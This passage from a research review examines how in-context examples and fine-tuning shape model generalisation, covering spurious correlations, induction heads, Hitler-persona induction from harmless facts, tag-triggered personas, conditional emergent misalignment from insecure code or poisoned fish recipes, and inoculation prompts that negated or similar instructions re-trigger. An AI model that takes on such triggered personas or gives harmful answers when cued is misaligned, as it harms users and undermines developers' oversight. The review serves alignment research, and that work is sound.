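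The evidence for mixing relevant and irrelevant examples within one prompt is weaker. Malu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on prompts whose examples are all random or all similar could learn to switch between ignoring the context and copying from it. But when they left out the paraphrases, a plain mixture of random and similar contexts did as well as the full method. They suggest that searches already return examples of varying relevance, which would provide contrast within a prompt without deliberate mixing.

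Contrastive contexts also don't teach a model whether to rely on similar wording or similar meaning. Their random examples usually differ from the test input in both, so the model can use either to find the useful example. The SQL task comes closer to training on near misses. For the question "Is molecule TR183 known to be a carcinogen?", the artificial neighbour pairs the same question about molecule KAC16 with the correct SQL for it. A model that copied that SQL unchanged would look up the wrong molecule. Contrastive contexts gave the best accuracy on this task at every level of similarity, but Malu and colleagues do not report how often models copied the wrong item.

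### Learning to ignore the background

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained models on cases where the wrong feature does mislead. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. The background is a spurious feature because it usually goes with the label in the examples but does not determine it. For a water bird on land, the many land birds on the same background are therefore near misses.

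Harutyunyan and colleagues used an existing image model, DINOv2, to turn each picture into a vector of 768 numbers. They then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters from scratch on sequences of up to 512 pictures and labels. In each class, 10% of the birds had the unusual background. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the transformer classified worst.

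Such a model is usually trained to predict each picture's label from the pictures and labels before it. A model trained this way scored 87% with four demonstrations and 85% with 512, so it ignored the demonstrations. Because the same kind of picture has the same label in every sequence, the model could store the rule in its weights. Training also encouraged it to use the background, which gave the right label for 90% of the training pictures.

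Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes. First, they shuffled the 768 entries of each picture vector, using the same order throughout a sequence and a new one for each sequence. A fixed rule about particular entries no longer works, so the model has to learn from the demonstrations. Shuffling doesn't change the distance between any two pictures in a sequence, so comparing pictures works as well as before.

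The second change was to put an extra test picture, called an intermediate query, after every demonstration and train only on these queries. Among the queries, each kind of bird appears on each background equally often, so following the background gives the right answer only half the time. The demonstrations keep the misleading correlation. An attention mask stops all other tokens from attending to the queries, so the model cannot use them as further examples. Balancing only the last picture in the sequence was not enough, because the model still learned to rely on the background in shorter prompts.

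DINOv2 represents birds much more clearly than backgrounds, which makes the task fairly easy. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version by adding a fixed vector to pictures with one background and subtracting it from pictures with the other. The added vector was as long as an average picture vector. These are the worst-group accuracies with 512 demonstrations:

| Method | Waterbirds | Amplified background |
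|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Balanced test inputs only | 86.9% | 82.1% |
| Shuffled entries only | 92.6% | 77.5% |
| Both changes | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| One-nearest-neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| Standard classifier | 88.5% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% |

The last three rows show conventional methods that learn only from the demonstrations in each prompt. The standard classifier minimises the average error, while GroupDRO minimises the error on the worst group and requires a group label for each example.

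On the original pictures, shuffling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With the amplified background, shuffling alone made the model worse, probably because it taught the model to compare pictures but not which features to compare. Balancing the test inputs alone hardly helped, since the model could still ignore its demonstrations. The model needed both changes to use the demonstrations and mostly discount the background.

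The nearest-neighbour method fails because of the distances between the pictures' vectors. If the added vector is perpendicular to the rest, two pictures with different backgrounds are at least 2 average vector lengths apart. Two pictures with the same background are at most about 1.4 lengths apart, as long as the angle between their original vectors is no more than 90 degrees. The nearest neighbour therefore shares the test input's background whenever the prompt contains a picture with that background. In terms of the earlier two-feature contest, the surface feature has far too much weight.

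With 16 demonstrations, each unusual combination of bird and background appears less than once on average. In this setting, the nearest-neighbour method scored 3.5% and the model trained with both changes scored 76%. The model must have learned during training to discount the background, because so few of the demonstrations could show that it was unreliable.

### Does the skill transfer?

The model trained on Waterbirds could learn new tasks that had no spurious feature. It distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 demonstrations. When Harutyunyan and colleagues swapped the two labels, its accuracy in the worst group fell by only about 5 points.

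The model trained on the original pictures failed when the spurious features were new. When it had to classify pictures with the amplified background, it got every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong. When it had to name the background, which made the bird the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9%. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to ignore the Waterbirds background in particular. Consistent with this, information about the background became harder to recover with each layer of the model.

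They then tried to teach the more general skill of working out from the demonstrations which feature to ignore. They built many tasks from photographs of 191 kinds of plants and animals. To create spurious features, they replaced up to 199 entries in some pictures' vectors with entries from the other class, and they changed which entries they replaced from task to task.

The best version reached 99.1% on the unusual examples of species it had never seen, though GroupDRO (99.0%) and the nearest-neighbour method (98.8%) did about as well. With 256 demonstrations, it also scored 92% on Waterbirds, slightly above all three conventional methods. On the amplified background, however, it scored 2%, compared with 79% for GroupDRO. In further tests, it performed well until the added vector was about 40% as long as an average picture vector. Varied training therefore helped the model handle a wider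 range of spurious features, but only ones that were not much stronger than those in training.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature was a negation word such as "never", which often goes with contradiction. The task left little room for improvement, but with 512 demonstrations, both changes together raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.7%. The conventional methods reached 86.5% to 87.6%.

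### Exact copies in training sequences

A model has to learn to find matches before it can learn which ones to trust. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) explain that this is hard because an induction head has two steps, carrying information forward and finding the match, and neither reduces the loss until the other works. If the current input is an exact copy of an earlier one, finding the match becomes trivial, so the model can learn the first step.

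Researchers tested this by training small transformers on sequences of eight labelled pictures followed by a test picture. On three sets of natural images and textures, the models learned to use the context when it contained copies of the test picture, but not when it contained other pictures of the same class instead. On a simpler set of handwritten characters, a single copy was enough. The tests used new classes, so the models had learned more than how to recognise pictures from training.

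Copies helped less with recordings of brain activity. Accuracy on three new data sets was 38%, 40% and 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. These models also trained with some labels swapped to make the task harder to memorise.

Ordinary text already contains many copies. Bratulić and colleagues found that even strings of 20 tokens often recur within a few pages of Wikipedia and other web text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliable those repetitions are. When Harutyunyan and colleagues deliberately replaced a quarter of the extra test inputs with copies of earlier demonstrations, training typically got past its initial plateau after about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000.

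It is less clear whether training on exact copies also encourages a model to copy, and Bratulić and colleagues did not test for this. In their sequences, the label of an exact copy is always right, so training never penalises a model for relying on a match. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads tend to be good at repeating whole sequences, which is harmless only if the rest of the sequence still applies.

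Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, show that too much repetition can teach a shortcut. Their models had to look up the value paired with a key. Repeating the relevant pair within the prompt made this skill appear up to four times sooner. But if the requested key always appears at least twice, a model can succeed without comparing keys, by giving the most frequent value in the prompt. Models trained with a lot of repetition did poorly on prompts without it, although some began to recover late in training.

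Near-duplicates can also cause problems in training. In *In-context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) arranged the training text so that related documents, rather than random ones, were next to each other. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven classification tasks with 32 demonstrations from 66% to 71%. The benefit depended on removing near-duplicates first. In smaller models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.3 with near-duplicates removed and 8.3 with them left in, about the same as with random documents (8.2). Shi and colleagues suggest that models may simply copy from the previous document when it is nearly identical, but they did not measure copying.

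### Practice with partial matches

The most direct test of training against near misses is in *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt gives three of the four combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must complete "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". The "zud" example is a near miss because it shares "big" with the test input but not "many", and copying its endings gives the wrong answer, "wug-or-um".

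Of 17 released models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one and three were in between. Size does not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly. Some models learn to avoid being misled by this near miss in ordinary training, but slowly. After 336 to 630 billion tokens of training, the word "many" began to affect OLMo-2-7B's choice more than the misleading ending did. The model did better than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens.

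Yang and colleagues then tried to produce the change directly. In a 360-million-parameter model, ten attention heads favoured the copied answer, and the researchers penalised these heads for attending to the misleading ending. The heads almost completely stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the right answer. Ordinary passages that define a term and later use it did not help a larger model either.

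Practice taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to tell a near miss from a real match. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of its training text with artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations of them. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the probability had fallen from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the right form 56% of the time. By the end of training, it was almost always right.

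In one variant, every combination the model had to write already appeared in the same document on another word. The model could solve these documents by finding the example that matched on both properties and ignoring those that matched on only one. Training on them worked as well as training on documents that required combinations they did not show, and the model could still write new combinations when tested. Learning to choose a full match over partial ones may therefore be enough to teach the more general skill of writing new combinations.

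Similar training brought five models of seven to eight billion parameters to near-perfect scores on the made-up words but did not reliably improve their scores on other tests of combining rules. Another kind of exercise, which defined a label and then asked a question that depended on the definition, raised accuracy on ordinary classification tasks with made-up labels by up to 17.6 points but had no effect on scores on the made-up words.

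### What the training data must contain

Training can discourage a model from relying on a kind of similarity only if doing so sometimes leads to a wrong answer. Suppose that in every training prompt, the useful demonstration resembles the test input in both content and surface features, while the others resemble it in neither. Giving more weight to either kind of similarity then reduces the loss. If some prompts contain a demonstration that matches the test input's surface features but has the wrong output for it, relying on those features increases the loss on those prompts.

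The successful training methods all include cases where similarity to the query is not a reliable sign of relevance. Contrastive contexts mix demonstrations that are worth using with others that are not, which teaches a model when to use its context. Training on the balanced pictures and the made-up words, which include lookalikes with the wrong answer, teaches it what to match on.

For the sorting prompt, an engineer could train on messages about late jackets, unwanted jackets, late kettles and unwanted kettles, so that the product never helps to predict the label. The Waterbirds results suggest that the model might then learn to ignore products. This would cause errors in a prompt that sorts messages by product, so a general-purpose model needs practice with both kinds of task. The engineer also has to know which feature is spurious, at least during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues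 avoided labelling real data by creating spurious features artificially, but the model did not learn to handle much stronger ones.

The models trained in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters. Malu and colleagues used no more than five demonstrations, trained each model on one task at a time and did not test classification, where a near miss most easily supplies a complete wrong answer. No one has yet trained a frontier-scale model on prompts that include near misses across many tasks, with the deciding feature changing from one task to the next, and then tested it on spurious features absent from its training.

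## Can a handful of examples change behaviour on unrelated questions?

In most experiments so far, the demonstrations and the test input belonged to the same task. A model that smooths over similar examples should rely on them less as the test input becomes less similar to them. Filling a prompt with examples about one subject and then asking about another is therefore a hard test for the smoothing account.

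In a February 2026 blog post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on narrow data can have this effect, which an earlier paper called "weird generalisation".

### Harmless facts about Hitler

The prompts for Llama 3.3 70B contained up to 32 questions and answers about the speaker's life. The answers fit Adolf Hitler, but each is harmless and none identifies him on its own. One gives the speaker's birthplace as Austria, near the German border, and others concern favourite music and daily habits.

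The model then answered one more question. Five of the possible questions tested identity by asking for the speaker's name, town of birth, year of birth and parents' names. The other five were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or what it thinks about gender roles. Berczi and colleagues asked each question 20 times, giving 100 answers of each kind for every number of facts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the others for alignment from 0 to 100.

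With about six facts, half of the identity answers matched Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. The alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 according to the post's summary, but in its detailed results the score was 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, including some on daily life and science, the score fell from about 91 to 74. The score hardly changed on questions about AI and society.

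Scores assigned by a model are a rough measure of alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer judge, GPT-5.4, with human ratings of 200 answers on a similar scale and found a correlation of only 0.60. Random errors of that size would largely average out over 100 answers, but a systematic bias would not. One of the five questions asks the model to invite historical figures to dinner, and a guest list in Hitler's voice would probably score badly just for being in character. So the alignment score may again partly measure whether the model has adopted Hitler's identity.

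The five questions are also more closely related to the facts than they look, because most of them ask for the speaker's wishes or opinions. The drop may be smaller on the broader set because the effect weakens as questions become less related to the facts, or because Hitler's answers to those questions would differ less from an assistant's.

### Which personas work

The effect varied widely between models and data sets:

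| Examples in the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hitler, GPT-4.1 | Identity levels off near 90%, alignment falls only to 70–80 |
| The Terminator, set in 1984, when he is a killer, Llama | About 30% evil answers with 32 examples |
| The same, GPT-4.1 | About 44% with one example, later 70–79% |
| US presidents | 40–60% president-related answers with 32 examples |
| German cities, Israeli dishes, bird names | Essentially none, even with 90 examples |

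Two other large open models also took on the Hitler persona, but more slowly than Llama. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the examples must point to a coherent character that the model knows well from training.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports this with 15 other personas, from Charles Darwin to an unnamed Athenian chronicler. On average, Llama took on the persona in 10% of answers when given six facts and 50% when given 32. The rate reached 80% to 100% for well-known figures but stayed at zero for obscure ones. Six facts are therefore not enough for every persona.

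This result is hard to explain if the model acts as a smoother that only averages the answers in its prompt. Two sets of biographical facts in the same format should be about equally close to a question about the speaker's name, yet only one changes the answer. The name also never appears in the prompt, so the model must recall it from its weights.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model comes to represent the persona's false beliefs as true. They used a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Biographical facts in the prompt changed the model's output but had little effect on what it represented as true, so the authors describe the change as role-play.

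The effect can also occur without a named person. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) put five economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The model's answers on other subjects shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning on 200 such pairs, but by much less. The prompt also presented the five answers as examples of how the model should respond, so the examples alone may not account for the shift.

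### Switching the persona on with a tag

Berczi and colleagues next mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as saying that an AI has no birthplace. They put start and end tags around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same tags, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time. Without them, it mostly answered as an assistant. When they tagged the assistant answers instead, the pattern reversed, and the model took on the Hitler persona when the question was untagged.

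Matching on form would produce this result. Suppose an unrelated question is equally far from all the examples in content, so only the tags distinguish the examples. If a mismatch in tags adds 1 to the squared distance and the bandwidth is 0.5, the examples with the same tag as the question receive 7.4 times the weight of the others, or 88% of the total. A meaningless tag can therefore decide the answer.

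However, Bayesian inference would also produce this result. The prompt contains both Hitler facts and assistant answers, so the speaker can't always be Hitler or always be an assistant, but a rule that makes the speaker depend on the tag explains both. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the model responds only to how much of the prompt is about Hitler, because that amount is the same for tagged and untagged questions.

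### When contrary examples strengthen the persona

Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then tried to reverse the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the ordinary answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the ordinary answers recovered only 14%.

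In the models from the first two passes, four or eight contrary answers made the persona stronger, and only larger numbers of answers weakened it. In one of these answers, the speaker says that as an AI it has no physical form and so wears no glasses, which is clear evidence that it is not Hitler. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format at first brought out the persona because it matched the fine-tuning data, which is also how misaligned behaviour from fine-tuning can resurface.

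Berczi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler persona only when a tag was present. Tagged answers that contradicted the persona reduced how often the model identified as Hitler on tagged questions from 60% to 0%, while untagged ones raised it to 72%. They interpret this as the model holding separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text, but then untagged answers should have left the tagged belief unchanged. If each figure rests on 100 answers, as in the main experiment, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 60% and 72% about 7% of the time.

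### The belief-dynamics model

Berczi and colleagues explain the S-shaped rise in identity with a model from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It treats a persona as a latent concept, a hidden cause that could explain the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a concept are its prior odds multiplied by how much better it explains the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each example adds some evidence. Bigelow and colleagues write

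log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m,

where N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α reduces the contribution of later examples. They include this reduction because earlier studies found that each further example improves a model's predictions less. The last term covers activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector that represents the concept to the model's internal activity. Here m is the size of that addition and a is its effect per unit.

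The probability of the concept is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve. Without steering, even odds occur at

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The table compares this model with a simple smoother, which gives each fact equal weight and gives the model's default behaviour the weight of six facts. The Bayesian curves start from a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. All three curves cross 50% at six facts.

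| Number of facts | Bayesian, α = 0 | Bayesian, α = 0.5 | Smoother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 97% | 82% | 60% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 98% | 71% |

Llama's identity score was close to 100% with 15 facts, so the Bayesian curves fit better. But this isn't decisive, because later layers can turn a moderate share of attention into a very confident answer, as the constant c did in the account of attention as gradient descent.

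Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. They didn't leave out any personas, so the result doesn't show that the formula can predict how many examples a new persona needs. They also fitted averages over many prompts and treated each concept as either present or absent.

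The formula also fits a task without personas, with a correlation of 0.96. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences from financial news with their sentiment labels permuted, so it had to learn new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model needed many more examples than for the personas, which supports the earlier suspicion that eight flipped demonstrations were too few to show whether small models can learn flipped labels.

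In all these tests, the examples and the test question were of the same kind. The formula includes the number of examples but not their distance from the question, so a good fit doesn't show that distance is irrelevant. The formula also doesn't by itself explain why the contrary examples strengthened the persona at first. If each one is evidence against the Hitler persona, the log-odds should fall from the start. Explaining the initial rise requires a further assumption, such as that the format of the examples also counts as evidence.

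In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not specify which concepts a model has or why some are similar. They propose that a model's beliefs are spread over a space in which related concepts are close together. As a model read stories sentence by sentence, its ratings of emotions such as happiness and fear moved along smooth paths in this space. This could connect the two accounts, because evidence for one concept could also be evidence for nearby concepts, much as a smoother spreads an example's influence over nearby inputs.

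### Does influence fade with distance?

A Nadaraya-Watson estimator averages its examples even when all of them are far away, so it does not by itself predict that distant examples lose their influence. Their influence fades only when something else competes for weight, such as an instruction or the model's default behaviour. With a Gaussian kernel and a competitor of fixed weight, the influence of k examples at distance d is proportional to k × exp(−d²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth. If six examples are enough for a question one bandwidth away, a question two bandwidths away needs about 27.

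The Hitler experiment gives some evidence against the smoothing explanation. The identity questions closely resemble the facts, and one asks again about the speaker's birthplace. The alignment questions resemble the facts less, so if smoothing were responsible, their answers should take more facts to change. But Berczi and colleagues report that both kinds of answer changed together as they added facts.

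However, this counts only against smoothing that compares inputs by wording or topic. In Han and colleagues' theorem, which links Bayesian prediction to kernel smoothing, the similarity of two inputs depends on how they affect the text that follows. By that measure, a question about a birthplace and one about ruling the world could be close, because the same speaker answers both.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, compared Bayesian and smoothing predictions. Their models predicted labels of 0 or 1 for 16 ordered positions. Usually the label is 0 below some threshold and 1 from there on, but sometimes it returns to 0 above an upper limit. If a few labels near the top are unexpectedly 0, a Bayesian predictor that allows for both rules changes its predictions above the likely limit but not well below it. A smoother's predictions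 change most next to the unexpected labels and gradually less further away, with no jump at the limit.

They tested 14 versions of language models with seven or eight billion parameters, and none showed the jump. When the prompt also contained eight complete example sequences, the change faded with distance from the unexpected labels, as smoothing predicts. Without those sequences, the change was about equally large at nearly all distances in all but one model, as if the models had only updated their estimates of how common each label was. Small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on both rules did show the jump, so the architecture can produce it.

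A Bayesian predictor that knows only the threshold rule would not show a jump either, because it would infer that the threshold had moved. But its response would be the same however the unexpected labels were arranged, whereas the language models' responses varied somewhat with the arrangement. Changing the prior probability of the second rule did not make the Bayesian predictor match the language models. These results are good evidence against that Bayesian account for unfamiliar number rules in small models. They don't rule out Bayesian selection among famous personas in larger models, because those models learned about the personas in training.

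Another result seems relevant to distance but leaves the question open. Li, Dai and colleagues gave four models eight example questions with evil answers, then tested them on 2,000 varied prompts. On average, the models' answers were more harmful the farther a prompt was from a set of insecure code that the researchers had used for fine-tuning (a correlation of +0.43). But the researchers did not measure distance from the eight examples. These were general questions, so prompts far from the code may have been close to the examples. A smoother could then produce the same correlation.

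### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better test would measure how many facts it takes to change the answers to questions at different distances. For each question, an experimenter would first record the model's ordinary answers and its answers when an instruction names the persona. The difference is the persona's full effect on that question. The experimenter would leave out questions where this effect is close to zero, since they are uninformative, then add facts one at a time and find the number that produces half the full effect.

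If the model infers a single hidden persona, that number should be the same for every question. If it smooths over topic or wording, the number should rise with distance from the facts. We would have to measure distance using the model's internal representation of each question before it sees any facts, because otherwise the persona could make the representations more similar.

A second comparison would keep the topics and format of the facts but draw each fact from a different person's life:

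| Facts | Question | If the model infers a persona | If it smooths over topic or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Birthplace | Answers in character | Answers from the closest fact |
| One person | Ruling the world | Answers in character | Little change |
| Many people | Birthplace | No consistent identity | Answers from the closest fact |
| Many people | Ruling the world | Little change | Little change |

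Sturgeon and colleagues tried a similar mixture, but measured the probe's scores rather than the model's answers. They compared falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed with falsehoods the figure would have rejected, and recorded how far the facts in the prompt shifted the scores in favour of the first kind. In Llama, the gap was 0.88 with matching facts, 0.67 with facts from other people's lives, and about 0.35 with ordinary encyclopaedia facts. Most of the shift therefore did not require facts about the right person, although the mixed facts could still have suggested a speaker from the past. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap, as we would expect if the model were inferring a particular person.

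## Do prompts that resemble training data trigger unintended behaviour?

The facts about Hitler changed Llama's answers only while they were in the prompt. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. Attention can't retrieve the fine-tuning examples later, since it only operates on tokens in the current context. When a prompt that resembles the fine-tuning data triggers unintended behaviour, it matches what the model learned from those examples, so the kernel smoother is only an analogy.

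### What carries over from the kernel smoother

The analogy rests on an identity that is exact for a single linear layer, which multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a matrix eₜxₜᵀ to W, where xₜ is the layer's input for training example t and eₜ is a correction to the layer's output that reduces the loss. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the trained layer's output is

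Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x).

The layer reapplies each correction in proportion to the dot product between the training input that produced it and the new input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) describes this as attention over training patterns without the softmax.

As in a smoother, a training example's influence is graded and depends on how the network represents the inputs. But without a softmax, the weights don't sum to one, some can be negative, and there is no attention temperature to adjust. Harmless examples in a prompt take weight away from harmful ones, whereas harmless training examples can help only through their own corrections to the model.

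The identity also doesn't cover a whole network, because all its layers change together during training. In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues found that fine-tuning often behaves like a kernel method if the task is framed as filling in a missing word (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022). That makes the analogy reasonable, but its details may not hold for other kinds of fine-tuning.

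### Misalignment that needs a cue

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as code with security holes that the user didn't ask for, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Mixing in harmless data seems to prevent it, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that misaligned behaviour can still appear when a prompt shares features with the misaligned training data. They call misalignment that appears only with such prompts conditional misalignment.

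In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. They then asked the model general questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers. The researchers highlight three sea-themed versions, none of which asked for a recipe. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, a question about making quick money in the maritime industry 4.3%, and one about a seafood dinner party 1.4%.

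The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful chats and tested the models on general questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string:

| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Misaligned without the format prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
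| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the format prompt, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers hardly depended on the share of insecure code in the training data. Similarity would explain this, because a request for Python resembles the code far more than the chats, however many chats there are. Ordinary questions resemble the chats, which would explain why the answers to them stayed safe even when chats made up only 10% of the data. But on some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mix of code and chats, which similarity alone doesn't predict.

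Harmless training worked better when it came after the training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chats. With the format prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions, compared with none from the original model.

### Does closeness to the training data predict the behaviour?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues tested this on 822 prompts from a public chatbot site. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each prompt and its average activity on the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues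 chose the best layer and grouped up to 20 prompts at a time, so the harm on a single prompt is harder to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts its alignment afterwards.

Matching the training data is different from matching the context. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, harm decreased as prompts got further from the code (correlation −0.75). When the prompt contained the eight evil examples described earlier, harm increased with distance from the code. The fine-tuning result is therefore not just due to prompts close to the code being easier to answer harmfully.

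Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to a question could move the harm score by more than 50 points out of 100, but the correlation between these changes in score and distance was close to zero. Li and colleagues fitted a direction in the model's activity to harm scores on other prompts, and it predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Some differences between prompts evidently affect the harm score much more than others, much as some differences matter more to an attention head that has learned its own measure of distance.

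Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested directly whether resemblance causes the behaviour, which a correlation can't show. They fine-tuned four models of three to eight billion parameters on good advice, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce the results. The models then gave similar advice about sensitive user data in mobile apps, where it violates privacy. The rate of misaligned answers to such questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Rewording the questions lowered these rates, but not to their original levels.

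This is the closest counterpart to a near miss that comes from training rather than from examples in the prompt. The training answers were right, and the new questions resembled the training questions in form but differed in whose data was at stake. In another round of fine-tuning, Bakman and colleagues made the two sets of questions less alike by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the representations of the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models also learned the training answers slightly less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so weaker learning may explain part of the fall.

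### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately tie bad behaviour to a cue. They add an instruction to the training examples that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that this works because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. It also notes that the model may learn to show the behaviour only when a trigger is present.

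Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling training data can trigger unintended behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler in a distinctive format, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question had the same format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, nine of these rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but they did so nearly every time when given the training instruction.

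Other instructions also triggered the Hitler persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the instruction to be funny. When the inoculation prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, only instructions very similar to it triggered the persona.

The identity for a linear layer suggests why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. Suppose a layer represents a system prompt with two numbers. The first is 3 if the prompt is about roleplay, and the second is +1 if it requests an unexpected character and −1 if it forbids one. The inoculation prompt is (3, 1), its opposite is (3, −1) and an empty prompt is (0, 0). The dot product of the inoculation prompt with itself is 10, with its opposite 8 and with the empty prompt 0. The opposite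 prompt therefore brings back 80% of what the layer learned. No training example corrects this, because none shows what to do when the instruction forbids the character.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for inoculation prompts built around a made-up token. The model often still showed misaligned behaviour when the prompt was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms. This behaviour depended more on the token than on its meaning.

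Wording is also an unreliable guide to which prompts act as triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt, then tried many other system prompts. In the smaller model, the rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.89 with the similarity of internal activity to the inoculated training examples, and at 0.67 with the similarity of the prompts' text. In models inoculated against writing in capital letters, the correlation for text similarity was weakly negative, while the correlation for internal activity still reached about 0.9.

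Kwon and colleagues measured this activity in the fine-tuned model just before it answered. If the activity already reflects the answer, prompts that elicit the same behaviour will produce similar activity, whatever caused that behaviour. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because they measured distances in the model before fine-tuning.

### Training on the model's own answers

Inoculation leaves weaker triggers when the training data are on-policy, meaning the model being trained wrote them. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same prompt. Since the model already gave such answers when told to, training had less to change. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned, versus 21.6% when another model wrote the training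 answers. Benign and opposite versions of the prompt triggered no misalignment. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

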